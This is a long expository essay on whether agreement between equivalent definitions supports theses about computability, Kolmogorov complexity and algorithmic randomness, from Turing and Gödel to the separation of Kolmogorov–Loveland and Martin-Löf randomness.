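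Turing's list may also leave out something that people do when they calculate, and he did not claim to have ruled this out. He wrote that all arguments for the thesis are fundamentally "appeals to intuition" and for that reason "rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

### From an analysis to axioms

Gödel had suggested a better approach in 1934. According to Church's letter, he proposed to leave effective calculability undefined, state axioms expressing its generally accepted properties, and "do something on that basis". Logicians began to carry this out more than forty years later.

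Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, observed that Turing's human calculator changes one symbol at a time, while a machine might change any number at once. In 1980 he gave four axioms for mechanical devices that work in discrete, deterministic steps, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them, however many of its parts operate in parallel. The axioms don't cover every conceivable machine. Newtonian physics, for example, sets no limit on the speed of a messenger, and Gandy pointed out that some Newtonian machines could compute more than a Turing machine can.

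Sieg's axioms concern a human calculator. They require each state of the calculation to contain exactly one part on which the calculator can act, such as the current column in a sum. This part must belong to one of finitely many kinds, and a fixed operation replaces it and leaves everything else unchanged. Sieg proved that Turing machines can simulate any system that satisfies the axioms, whether or not it uses a tape.

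Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted axioms that do not prescribe a particular way of representing states, as Gandy's and Sieg's do. Informally, they propose four:

- An algorithm determines a sequence of states for each valid input.
- The states are mathematical structures, and it makes no difference what their elements are called.
- Some fixed, finite description governs the move from each state to the next.
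- At the start, only "undeniably computable" operations are available.

The first three conditions also apply to algorithms on real or complex numbers, including those for Blum, Shub and Smale's machines, which can compare two real numbers exactly in a single step. The fourth rules those out. For functions on whole numbers, it allows only basic arithmetic at the start, and Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that every function computed under these conditions is recursive. Their proof needs only the undisputed assumption that a few operations such as addition are computable, whereas Church had to assume that every step of every algorithm is recursive.

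Jack Copeland replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a proof from axioms convinces only people who accept that the axioms give a satisfactory account of effective calculability. The claim that they do is a further thesis like Church's, and just as unproved. According to Boker and Dershowitz, defenders of provability answer that every proof starts from principles, and that mathematicians accept axioms for sets without first proving that the axioms capture the idea of a set.

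Copeland is right that a gap remains between the informal concept and the formal one, but these proofs make it easier to inspect. Someone who doubts one of them can say which axiom fails, instead of having to search all possible methods of calculation for a counterexample, as a critic of Church's original proposal must.

### Gödel's praise and Gödel's complaint

None of this explains why Gödel, in 1946, praised computability for something close to agreement between definitions. He told the Princeton conference that computability was important largely because it was "absolute", meaning that it does not depend on the formalism one chooses. Provability does depend on the formalism. For example, arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency, but stronger systems can. Gödel had observed in 1936 that stronger systems of arithmetic make no more functions computable. If a strong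 system proves the correct equation f(n) = m for every n, one can compute f(n) by searching through the system's proofs until the equation turns up, and a much weaker system can describe that search.

But the search works only if one can recognize a proof mechanically. Gödel's 1946 claim was about every formal system, so it requires a definition of "formal system". Sieg notes that defining it by recursiveness, while also holding that recursiveness is the right account of formality, would be subtly circular, which is the same stumbling block as before. By the 1960s Gödel was taking his definition of a formal system from Turing, and he wrote that the earlier equivalent definitions were "much less suitable". In 1946, moreover, he had cited absoluteness to explain why the concept was important, not to show that its definition was correct.

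Gödel's 1972 note looks like a retreat from his acceptance of Turing's analysis. He took Turing to have argued that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". He thought that a person has finitely many distinguishable states of mind at any stage, but that their number might grow without limit as the person understands more and more abstract terms. His example was formulating ever stronger axioms of infinity in set theory, though he admitted that nobody could yet turn this into a well-defined procedure.

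Kleene replied that an algorithm is something one mathematician can describe completely to another in a finite conversation, before anyone applies it, so the description can't include states of mind that develop only afterwards. Sieg adds that Turing's 1936 argument concerned calculation by rote, which should not involve growth in understanding. He also says that Turing never claimed what Gödel attributed to him.

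On this reading, Gödel's complaint does not withdraw his earlier praise. He still identified mechanical procedures with Turing machines, but was also looking for a kind of procedure that would be systematic without being mechanical. The word "effective" may therefore have covered two concepts, much as Carnap found that "probability" did. The definitions of the 1930s all addressed the mechanical concept, so their agreement could not have revealed the other.

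### What agreement adds once a definition has a grounding

Juliette Kennedy's idea of grounding fits most of this record. In Kennedy's account, the agreement between λ-definability and recursiveness gave only weak support to either, because nobody had convincingly tied one of them to the informal concept. Turing's analysis did so, and after that the agreement counted as important evidence. Turing made a similar point in 1937, when he wrote that for those who find the machine definition more convincing, the equivalence proof "provides a justification for Church's calculus".

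An equivalence theorem extends the support for Turing's definition to all the others. Whether it also supports Turing's analysis depends on what one doubts about that analysis. The λ-calculus has no tape and doesn't limit the length of the expression that someone may replace in a single step, yet it yields the same functions. This is some reassurance that Turing lost nothing by requiring a tape and limiting how much of it a person can take in at once. But it doesn't address the worry that people can take some non-recursive step, because the λ-calculus has no such steps either. Agreement helps justify the assumptions that the definitions don't share. They all assume that each step is recursive, and only Turing's analysis addresses that assumption.

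Grounding also relies on people recognizing their own concept in the analysis, and the analysis may have changed that concept. The logician Wilfrid Hodges has argued that work like Turing's creates intuitions, so its readers can no longer consult the ones they had before. Gödel's acceptance of Turing's analysis is useful evidence because he had already thought hard about calculability and rejected two definitions of it, one of them his own, before he read Turing.

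Finally, grounding one informal concept doesn't automatically ground related ones. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell cited the agreement between Turing, Church, Post and others as evidence about what machines in general can do. Copeland calls this the "equivalence fallacy", because those definitions analyzed what a person can calculate by rote, and Gandy needed new axioms to draw conclusions about machines. Shagrir argues in *Effective computation by human and machine* that if Turing and Church did mean human calculation, then the notion of effective computability has changed since 1936. In that case Turing's argument, however good, supports only the thesis as he understood it, and the newer notion needs its own grounding.

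## Algorithmic complexity, where definitions agree up to a constant

All universal machines compute the same functions, but they may need programs of different lengths to do it. The difference matters for *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s by the length of the shortest program that prints it. On a machine U, the complexity of a string x is

C_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

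where U(p) is what U prints when it runs the program p, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A short loop prints a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to go around. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can have one. This is why incompressibility can serve as a definition of randomness.

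### Three people, one definition

Ray Solomonoff had the idea first. He had studied at the University of Chicago, where Carnap taught probability, and he wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. For this he wanted a single assignment of probabilities to strings that anyone could start from before seeing data. He outlined the theory in a technical report in November 1960 and published it in full in 1964. Vitanyi's *Obituary*, a tribute to Solomonoff, describes complexity as a side product of this work.

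Kolmogorov, who was interested in information and randomness, published his definition in 1965. He later said he had reached it in 1963–64, before learning of Solomonoff's work. Gregory Chaitin began with program size itself. He measured the size of particular Turing machines in his 1966 paper, but did not construct a machine whose programs are as short as possible up to a constant until his 1969 paper (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*).

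The three worked independently and had different aims, but each used the length of the shortest program as the measure and took the 1930s account of computability for granted. Church, Gödel and Turing, by contrast, had arrived at definitions that looked different. The agreement among the later three suggests that the idea was a natural next step from Turing's work, but it is weaker evidence that program length captures what people mean by complexity.

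### The invariance theorem

The definition depends on the choice of machine, but Solomonoff and Kolmogorov both saw that this choice matters less than one might expect. A machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. The string v is an interpreter for V, or, in Solomonoff's phrase, "translation instructions".

Such machines exist. If all the machines are listed as V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, U can select which one to imitate by counting the zeros before the first 1 in its input. No zeros selects V₁, one zero selects V₂, and so on. U treats everything after that first 1 as the program.

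The *invariance theorem* says that for a universal machine U and any machine V, there is a constant c such that for every string x

C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + c.

To prove it, let p be the shortest program that prints x on V. Then vp prints x on U, and its length is C_V(x) + |v|. Set c = |v|, which doesn't depend on x because the interpreter v is the same for every x. If V is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

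Kolmogorov's requirement was weaker than universality. He called a machine optimal if it satisfies the inequality for every V, whether or not it does so by running interpreters. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can be optimal, but it can't be universal in Solomonoff's sense. Bauwens and his coauthors prove that the two requirements nevertheless yield exactly the same class of complexity functions. The requirements therefore agree exactly on which functions qualify as Kolmogorov complexity, though neither singles out one function.

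### What a constant can hide

Suppose that machines A and B can each simulate the other with a 10,000-bit interpreter. If a string of a billion bits has complexity 600,000,000 on A, its complexity on B is between 599,990,000 and 600,010,000, a difference of less than 0.002%. If a string of 100 bits has complexity 40 on A, the theorem implies only that its complexity on B is at most 10,040. This bound is useless, since B can presumably print any 100-bit string with a program not much longer than the string.

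The theorem also doesn't determine which of two short strings is simpler, because it guarantees that A and B rank two strings in the same order only if their complexities on A differ by more than 20,000 bits. Even basic properties of the number can depend on the machine. Bauwens and colleagues note that every complexity is even on some universal machines and odd on others.

The constant can be as large as one likes. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string s of a million random bits and an ordinary universal machine, U_nice. He then defines U_bad as follows:

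- Given the program 0, U_bad prints s.
- Given 1 followed by y, it does whatever U_nice does with y.

U_bad is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for U_nice makes it run on U_bad. U_bad gives s a complexity of one bit, while U_nice almost certainly gives it a complexity near a million. This fits the invariance theorem, since an interpreter for U_bad has to contain s. The same trick works for any other string.

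Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that how much two machines can differ on complexity depends on whether one fixes the machines or the string first. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the strings get longer. But someone who asks about "the" complexity of a particular string has fixed the string first, and the difference can then be anything, depending on the choice of machines.

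### Plain, prefix-free and monotone programs

Kolmogorov's definition is now called *plain* complexity. It doesn't count the information that marks where a program ends, which has to come from outside the program. *Prefix-free* complexity, written K, requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so each program marks its own end. Putting a plain program's length in front of it, in a code that marks its own end, makes the program prefix-free. For an n-bit program this adds about 2 log₂ n + 2 bits, or 62 bits for a program of a billion bits.

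No code can reduce this extra length to a constant. For each prefix-free program p, a fraction 2^(−|p|) of all infinite sequences of coin tosses begin with p. No sequence begins with two of these programs, so the fractions add up to at most 1. If K(x) were at most |x| + c for every x, the 2^n strings of length n would contribute at least 2^(−c) to the sum for every n, and the sum would be infinite. But plain complexity is always at most |x| plus a constant, since a machine can copy its input. The difference between the two measures is therefore unbounded, though it grows only logarithmically.

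*Monotone* complexity uses a machine that reads a stream of bits and prints a stream of bits. A program counts as a description of x if its output begins with x, even if it never stops. The program "print zeros forever" therefore describes every string of zeros, so all of them have a complexity below some fixed constant. Under plain complexity, a program must also encode where to stop, which takes about 30 bits for a typical length near a billion.

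The prefix-free version contains a better example of agreement. One can feed the machine coin tosses and ask how likely it is to print x, instead of looking for the shortest program for x. This probability, m(x), is the sum of 2⁻|ᵖ| over all programs p that print x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reviews Leonid Levin's *coding theorem*, by which −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to an additive constant. The longer programs, though infinite in number, therefore make m(x) at most a constant factor larger than the shortest program's contribution alone.

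One can even define prefix-free complexity without mentioning machines. Consider whole-number functions f on strings such that a computation can approximate f(x) from above and the sum of 2^(−f(x)) over all x is at most 1. Some of these functions are smallest up to a constant, and Bauwens and colleagues show that they are exactly the prefix-free complexity functions. These results compare different ideas (length, chance and an abstract minimum), whereas the invariance theorem compares versions of one idea, so they are better evidence that the notion is robust. Like the theorem, they leave the constant unspecified.

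### Solomonoff's prior

To predict a sequence, Solomonoff needed the probability M(x) that a universal monotone machine fed with coin tosses prints output that begins with x. If x is the data so far, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Vitanyi gives the example of a sequence whose odd-numbered bits are random and whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π. The formula eventually predicts the digits of π with near certainty and gives the other bits a probability close to one half.

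The choice of machine matters more here, because complexity appears in an exponent. If an interpreter for V on U is c bits long, coin tosses produce it with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so M_U(x) is at least 2⁻ᶜ times M_V(x). An additive constant c in complexity therefore becomes a factor of up to 2ᶜ in a hypothesis's starting weight, which is about 10³⁰¹⁰ for a 10,000-bit interpreter. Evidence can overcome a factor that large, but it takes 10,000 observations if each one doubles the odds in favor of the disadvantaged hypothesis.

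Solomonoff's main defense was a 1978 theorem. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the total expected squared error of his predictions is finite, even over an infinite future, and its bound is related to the distribution's complexity. Changing the machine changes the bound, but the errors still tend to zero.

This agreement is weaker than the agreement between Carnap's later prediction rules. Those rules all end up following the observed frequencies, so their predictions converge on every sequence that has a limiting frequency. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) proves that for every universal machine there is another, and a sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge. Such sequences have probability zero under any computable distribution, so Solomonoff's theorem still holds.

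*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises a more practical problem. No computer can calculate M, so the usual response is to use a computable approximation. But a diagonal argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. The argument constructs this sequence by choosing, at each step, a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The approximations therefore lose the guarantee of convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless.

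### An ideal agent with a bad machine

A predictor keeps receiving data that can correct a bad prior, but an agent that also acts may never collect that data. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an uncomputable ideal agent. It weights every computable environment using a prior like Solomonoff's and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI behave absurdly.

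Their "dogmatic" prior starts from any computable policy π. It puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose this environment has 99.9% of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Departing from π is then worth at most 0.001 in expectation, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than that from following it. Observations can't correct this, because the dogmatic environment and the normal one look identical to an agent that follows π. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same and score worse than someone guessing at random.

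Leike and Hutter's calculations suggest that requiring short interpreters would not be enough to exclude such machines. In this example, the bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with about 10 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to imitate the bad one, it needs an interpreter roughly as long as a description of π, the threshold and the ordinary machine, and that description may be short if π is simple.

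The result also undermines a proposed definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they formalized it as

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν, w(ν) is the weight of that environment under the universal prior, and the sum covers all computable environments. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. With different machines, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

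The bound from the invariance theorem still holds but is too weak to help, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a factor of 1,000 can turn a score of 0.999 into 0.001. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Adding deliberate exploration can make an agent's average performance approach the best still attainable, regardless of which machine is chosen. But the agent then has to try actions that it expects will greatly reduce its reward, and it can also meet this standard by falling into a trap from which nothing good is attainable.

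### The search for a natural machine

Nearly everyone would say U_bad is contrived. Müller tried to formalize this judgment, starting from the observation that contrived machines are hard to imitate. U_nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate U_bad, while U_bad needs only one to imitate U_nice.

He imagined a random walk among universal machines. After reading a random bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some machine, perhaps a different one, would, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. The walk goes straight from U_bad to U_nice, but getting back requires a very long, unlikely sequence of bits. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would measure how natural the machines are, and one could average complexity over all of them.

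No such shares exist. Müller constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which the first passes the walk on to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but then one has to choose the set.

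Müller's second argument is more general. If we apply the same reversible, computable relabeling of strings to the output of every machine in any set with stable shares, the new set works just as well and may favor different strings. Such a relabeling is like listing the velocities of the particles in a box of gas before their positions instead of after. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constants must fail. The argument assumes that no labeling is more natural than another. Someone who rejects that assumption could still defend a preferred machine, but would need a reason from outside the theory.

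Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine before giving up. According to Sterkenburg, he came to regard the choice as an unavoidable, subjective expression of what one already knows. Sterkenburg makes this precise with a theorem that two definitions give the same set of priors. One definition feeds coin tosses to universal machines, and the other takes a weighted average, with computable weights, over a certain broad class of hypotheses. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights.

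The same theorem casts doubt on the popular view that the prior justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Feeding the machines tosses of a biased coin gives the same class of priors. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has probability 0.35 and a program of two 0s has probability 0.01, so shorter programs are no longer automatically more probable. The guarantee of good prediction in the long run comes from giving every hypothesis in the class some weight, and Sterkenburg sees no clear role left for simplicity. In this case, an equivalence between definitions weakens the claim that one of them reveals what the concept is really about.

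Sterkenburg applies this to recent work on deep learning. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can compress, and suggested a link to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be significant but objects to using one compression algorithm as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. Every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal on some universal machine.

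### How large the constants are in practice

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can reply that nobody uses machines like U_bad. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands", which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. In 1977 Levin proposed a specific machine and thought the constants might be as low as several tens of bits. He added that reducing them to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means.

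John Tromp later designed a very compact language in which a universal program takes 425 bits. Even in this language, a standard inequality about the complexity of pairs of strings holds with a constant of 1,876. Bauwens and colleagues give a rougher estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 bits for such constants, based on 1980s interpreters for languages such as Pascal, which could fit into several kilobytes. They also show how to build a machine for which a hundred chosen inequalities have constants of about 10, but a machine tailored to those inequalities isn't necessarily a natural one.

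Constants of this size can change the result of a statistical test, though they are harmless when measuring the complexity of a novel. Any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so improbability alone can't explain why 1,000 heads in a row look suspicious. One way to explain the suspicion is to multiply the probability of the outcome by 2 to the power of its complexity, so that a smaller product is stronger evidence against the coin. For an outcome of complexity 900, the product is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is overwhelming evidence. On a machine that gives the same outcome a complexity of 1,000, a difference Kolmogorov would have accepted, the product is 1 and there is no evidence against the coin at all.

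A safer defense is to assert only what is true on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for a theory that uses algorithmic probability to predict what an observer will see, counting only results that don't depend on the machine as the theory's predictions. Much of the mathematics holds on every machine. For instance, no computer program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, or even come within a fixed distance of it, for all strings. But this defense can't give a short string a definite complexity, because the value depends on the choice of machine.

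The choice of machine matters less for infinite sequences. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) considers sequences whose first N bits always have prefix-free complexity at least N − c, for some constant c. The smallest such c depends on the machine, but a sequence that meets this condition on one universal machine meets it on all of them.

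## Random sequences and their competing groups of equivalent definitions

Incompressibility doesn't depend on the choice of machine, so it can define a *random* infinite sequence, one that resembles an endless record of fair coin tosses. Two other definitions, based on statistical tests and on betting, yield the same class of sequences. But several narrower and wider classes also have equivalent definitions of these three kinds, so it is hard to say what the agreement proves.

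### Von Mises's definition and Ville's counterexample

Richard von Mises, who wanted to base probability theory on random sequences, proposed the first definition in 1919. For a fair coin, the proportion of 1s must tend to one half, both in the whole sequence and in every subsequence that a gambler could pick out by a rule based only on earlier bits, such as "take each bit that follows three 0s". A gambler then can't gain an edge by choosing when to bet. Von Mises did not specify which rules to allow, and allowing every rule would leave no random sequences, because for any sequence some rule happens to pick out only 1s. Church later suggested allowing only the computable rules (Downey, Hirschfeldt and colleagues, *Calibrating Randomness*).

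In 1939 Jean Ville found a sequence that meets this definition but in which the 0s never outnumber the 1s, however far one counts. In fair coin tosses, the lead almost surely switches between 0s and 1s infinitely often. A gambler can also win without limit on Ville's sequence, either by varying the size of the bet or by betting one dollar on 1 every time. A gambler who starts with one dollar and uses the second method always has one dollar plus the lead of 1s over 0s. That lead must grow without limit, because otherwise it would keep returning to some lowest value, and from some point on the bit after each return would always be a 1. A computable rule could then select exactly those bits and get only 1s from that point on, which von Mises's definition forbids.

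### Three definitions of one class

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf replaced von Mises's selection rules with statistical tests in general. A *Martin-Löf test* is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, where a sequence of fair coin tosses lands in Uₘ with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. A single program must list, for every m, the finite beginnings that put a sequence in Uₘ. A sequence fails the test if it is in every Uₘ. In a test for whether every second bit is 0, for example, Uₘ contains the sequences in which the first m of those bits are 0. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no such test.

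One universal test can replace all the others, because any sequence that fails one of them also fails the universal test. If the original tests are numbered test 0, test 1 and so on, level n of the universal test is the union of level n + k + 1 of every test k. The probabilities of these levels add up to at most 2⁻ⁿ.

The second definition is incompressibility. For some constant c and every n,

K(first n bits) ≥ n − c

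where K is prefix-free complexity. Plain complexity would not work here, because no sequence meets the condition. Suppose a sequence begins 101. Put a 1 in front to get 1101, which is 13 in binary, and look at the next 13 bits. A machine that receives only those 13 bits can count them, write 13 in binary, drop the first 1 and so recover 101. It has saved three bits. Starting with the first m bits instead saves m bits, apart from a constant, and this works for any sequence. Leonid Levin, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Chaitin avoided the problem by changing which programs count.

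The third definition uses a *martingale*, a function d that gives a gambler's capital after each possible string of bits. The game is fair, so d(x) is the average of d(x0) and d(x1) for every string x. A sequence is random if the capital along it stays bounded under every martingale whose values a program can approximate from below.

The first two definitions are equivalent by the *Levin–Schnorr theorem*. To prove that a compressible sequence fails a test, let Uₘ contain every sequence that has a beginning x with K(x) < |x| − m. A program can list these beginnings by running all prefix-free programs in parallel. Fair tosses produce x with probability 2^(−|x|), which is less than 2^(−m) × 2^(−K(x)). The numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1 over all strings x, so Uₘ has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence that violates the incompressibility condition for every c is in every Uₘ, so it fails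 the test. Conversely, a sequence that fails a test is compressible, because the beginnings listed by the test are so improbable in total that a prefix-free code can give each of them an unusually short program.

Schnorr proved that the betting definition is equivalent too. Given a test, let dₘ(x) be the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses starting with x is in Uₘ. This is a martingale that starts at 2⁻ᵐ or less and reaches 1 once the tosses so far guarantee that the sequence is in Uₘ. The sum of the dₘ starts at no more than 1 and grows without limit on any sequence that fails the test.

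### The thesis and the history behind it

The *Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis* is the claim that these definitions capture the intuitive concept of a random sequence. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye took the definitions' equivalence as evidence for the thesis. Others had already taken the equivalence of definitions of computability as evidence for the Church–Turing thesis.

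The three ideas are different, but their histories overlap. According to the survey *Randomness*, Martin-Löf proposed his definition while visiting Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964–65 and studying how the complexity of a sequence's beginnings oscillates. The complexity definition matched his only after Levin, Schnorr and Chaitin had modified it. The change was sensible, but it weakens the evidence, as a similar change did with quantum Turing machines. Joseph Miller and Liang Yu later found a condition on plain complexity that also yields Martin-Löf's class, but they knew which class to aim for.

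### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr, who had helped prove the equivalence, thought that Martin-Löf's tests were too strong. The program in a Martin-Löf test lists the beginnings in Uₘ but may give no way to compute the probability of Uₘ. As a result, a program can only approximate the values of the corresponding martingale from below. At any stage a gambler knows a minimum for d(x0) and d(x1), but either may turn out to be higher, so the gambler may never know how to divide the money between the two outcomes.

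Schnorr argued in 1971 that a sequence should fail to be random only if "there is an effective process in which this failure becomes evident". He therefore considered two wider classes. A sequence is *computably random* if no computable martingale succeeds on it. It is *Schnorr random* if no computable martingale succeeds fast enough for the gambler to notice, meaning that the gambler's capital exceeds some computable, ever-growing target infinitely often. Schnorr proposed the second class as the correct one.

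The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* raises several difficulties for this proposal. There is a Schnorr random sequence whose even-numbered bits can be used to compute all the odd-numbered bits, and vice versa. Another Schnorr random sequence fails von Mises's original requirement, so a gambler could exploit it just by choosing when to bet. The entry adds that evidence for a property is normally distinct from the property itself, so a sequence might fail to be random without anyone being able to tell.

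Martin-Löf randomness also includes some odd sequences, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal prefix-free machine halts when its input bits are chosen by coin tosses. A program can approximate Ω from below as closely as one likes, although no program can compute how close each approximation is. Someone who thinks that no random sequence could have such a simple specification will want stronger tests. Schnorr, however, wanted weaker tests than Martin-Löf's.

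### Letting the gambler choose the order

One possible reply to Schnorr was to give computable gamblers more freedom. In *Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness*, a gambler may read the bits in any order, choosing each position based on the bits seen so far, and may look at a bit without betting on it. The gambler's capital is fully computable, as Schnorr required. If this definition had yielded Martin-Löf's class, Schnorr's objection would have been much weaker.

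Whether Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is equivalent to Martin-Löf randomness was still an open question in October 2026, when Petrović (2026) reviewed its history in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* The next month, Liu and Meng (2026) proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that the two classes are different. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, but some Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequences are not Martin-Löf random. Liu and Meng used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help develop the proof.

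Their proof exploits the difference between checking a pattern and betting on it. Suppose three bits scattered through a sequence must contain an even number of 1s. Anyone who has read all three can check this, but a gambler can profit only by knowing which positions belong together before reading the last one. Liu and Meng impose many such equations on infinitely many separate blocks of bits. A set of r independent equations holds with probability 2⁻ʳ, and there are 2ᵈ programs of length d that might describe one. If level m of a test accepts a set only when r is at least 2d + m + 1, the probability that at least one accepted set holds is at most 2⁻ᵐ. The test can therefore include every candidate without identifying the right one, but a gambler has to find it. To make that difficult, Liu and Meng hide each block of r² positions in a pool of r⁸. They show that, however a computable strategy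 chooses its positions, its capital almost surely stays bounded on the sequence.

The two classes are still close. Wolfgang Merkle and colleagues had shown that if one splits a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence into two by a computable rule, at least one half is Martin-Löf random. Petrović found that computable betting can detect every failure of Martin-Löf randomness if one first spreads the sequence out. The first bit goes in position 1, the second in position 2 or 3 depending on the first, the third in one of positions 4 to 7 depending on the first two, and so on. The remaining positions can contain anything. If the original sequence is not Martin-Löf random, at least one of two fixed computable strategies succeeds on the new one. This partly answers Schnorr, since both strategies are fully computable, but they bet on a re-encoded sequence instead of the original.

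### Porter's uniqueness condition

In *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021), Christopher Porter argues that the equivalence is not evidence for the thesis. He holds that agreement between definitions shows they capture a concept only if no rival group of definitions of the same concept agree with each other on a different class. Randomness fails this uniqueness condition several times over, as the following table shows. Each row describes one class, from largest to smallest.

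| Class | Tests | Machines that must not compress the sequence | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr random | The probability of each Uₘ is computable | Prefix-free machines with a computable probability of stopping | Computable martingales that succeed at a noticeable rate |
| Computably random | A computable bound limits how much of Uₘ follows each beginning | Prefix-free machines with a similar bound | All computable martingales |
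| Martin-Löf random | A program lists each Uₘ | All prefix-free machines | Martingales a program can approximate from below |
| 2-random | As above, with access to the halting problem | As above, with access to the halting problem | As above, with access to the halting problem |

In the last row, the programs can look up whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, so they can compute Ω, which is therefore not 2-random. The same proofs of equivalence work, because they don't depend on the programs lacking this information. Giving the programs still more information leads to 3-randomness and beyond, so there are infinitely many rival groups. The 2-random sequences also have a definition of their own. Miller, in *Every 2-Random Real Is Kolmogorov Random*, and three other mathematicians showed that a sequence is 2-random exactly when, for some fixed c, its first n bits have plain complexity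 of at least n − c for infinitely many n. No sequence can meet this bound for *every* n.

Counting equivalent definitions gives no good reason to choose between Martin-Löf randomness and Schnorr randomness. Supporters of Martin-Löf's class could reply that its definitions arose naturally, while others had to be reverse-engineered. This is partly true, since Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths published the compression definition of Schnorr randomness in 2004, more than thirty years after Schnorr's own work. But the definitions of Martin-Löf's class weren't found independently either, and both groups are still growing. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) gives new characterizations of both kinds of randomness, based on when different forecasters' probabilities converge.

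Read strictly, Porter's condition would also rule out the argument from agreement for computability, because Péter's variants of primitive recursion would count as a rival group. A rival group matters only if its definitions are reasonably distinct and no direct test has eliminated it, and Péter's variants meet neither requirement. The objections to Schnorr randomness may be enough to eliminate it, but they don't apply to 2-randomness, which defines a narrower class than Martin-Löf's.

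### What schematic equivalence saves

Porter proposes that the real equivalence is between schemes for producing definitions, which he calls *schematic equivalence*. In one scheme a random sequence passes every test of some kind, in another no machine of some kind compresses it, and in the third no strategy of some kind succeeds on it. Once someone chooses how much computing power to allow and specifies the tests, machines and strategies accordingly, the resulting definitions coincide. This would explain why the agreement recurs at every level. It also gives mathematicians a reason to look for the rest when they have only one or two definitions of a class, as Downey and Griffiths did.

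A theorem of Ville's, which doesn't involve computation, supports this account. It states that a set of sequences has probability zero exactly when some martingale succeeds on every sequence in it. Downey and colleagues describe Schnorr's betting theorem as a direct effective version of this result, so part of the agreement existed before anyone decided what "effective" should mean.

Schematic equivalence still supports a weaker argument from confluence. It is good evidence that typicality, incompressibility and unpredictability are closely connected, and that people who prefer different ones of these ideas may be talking about the same subject. It does not settle how much computing power to allow, which matters because stronger tests make fewer sequences random. Computability has no such free parameter, since using a stronger formal system does not make more functions computable. Also, no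 one has analyzed "effective test" as convincingly as Turing analyzed a human calculator.

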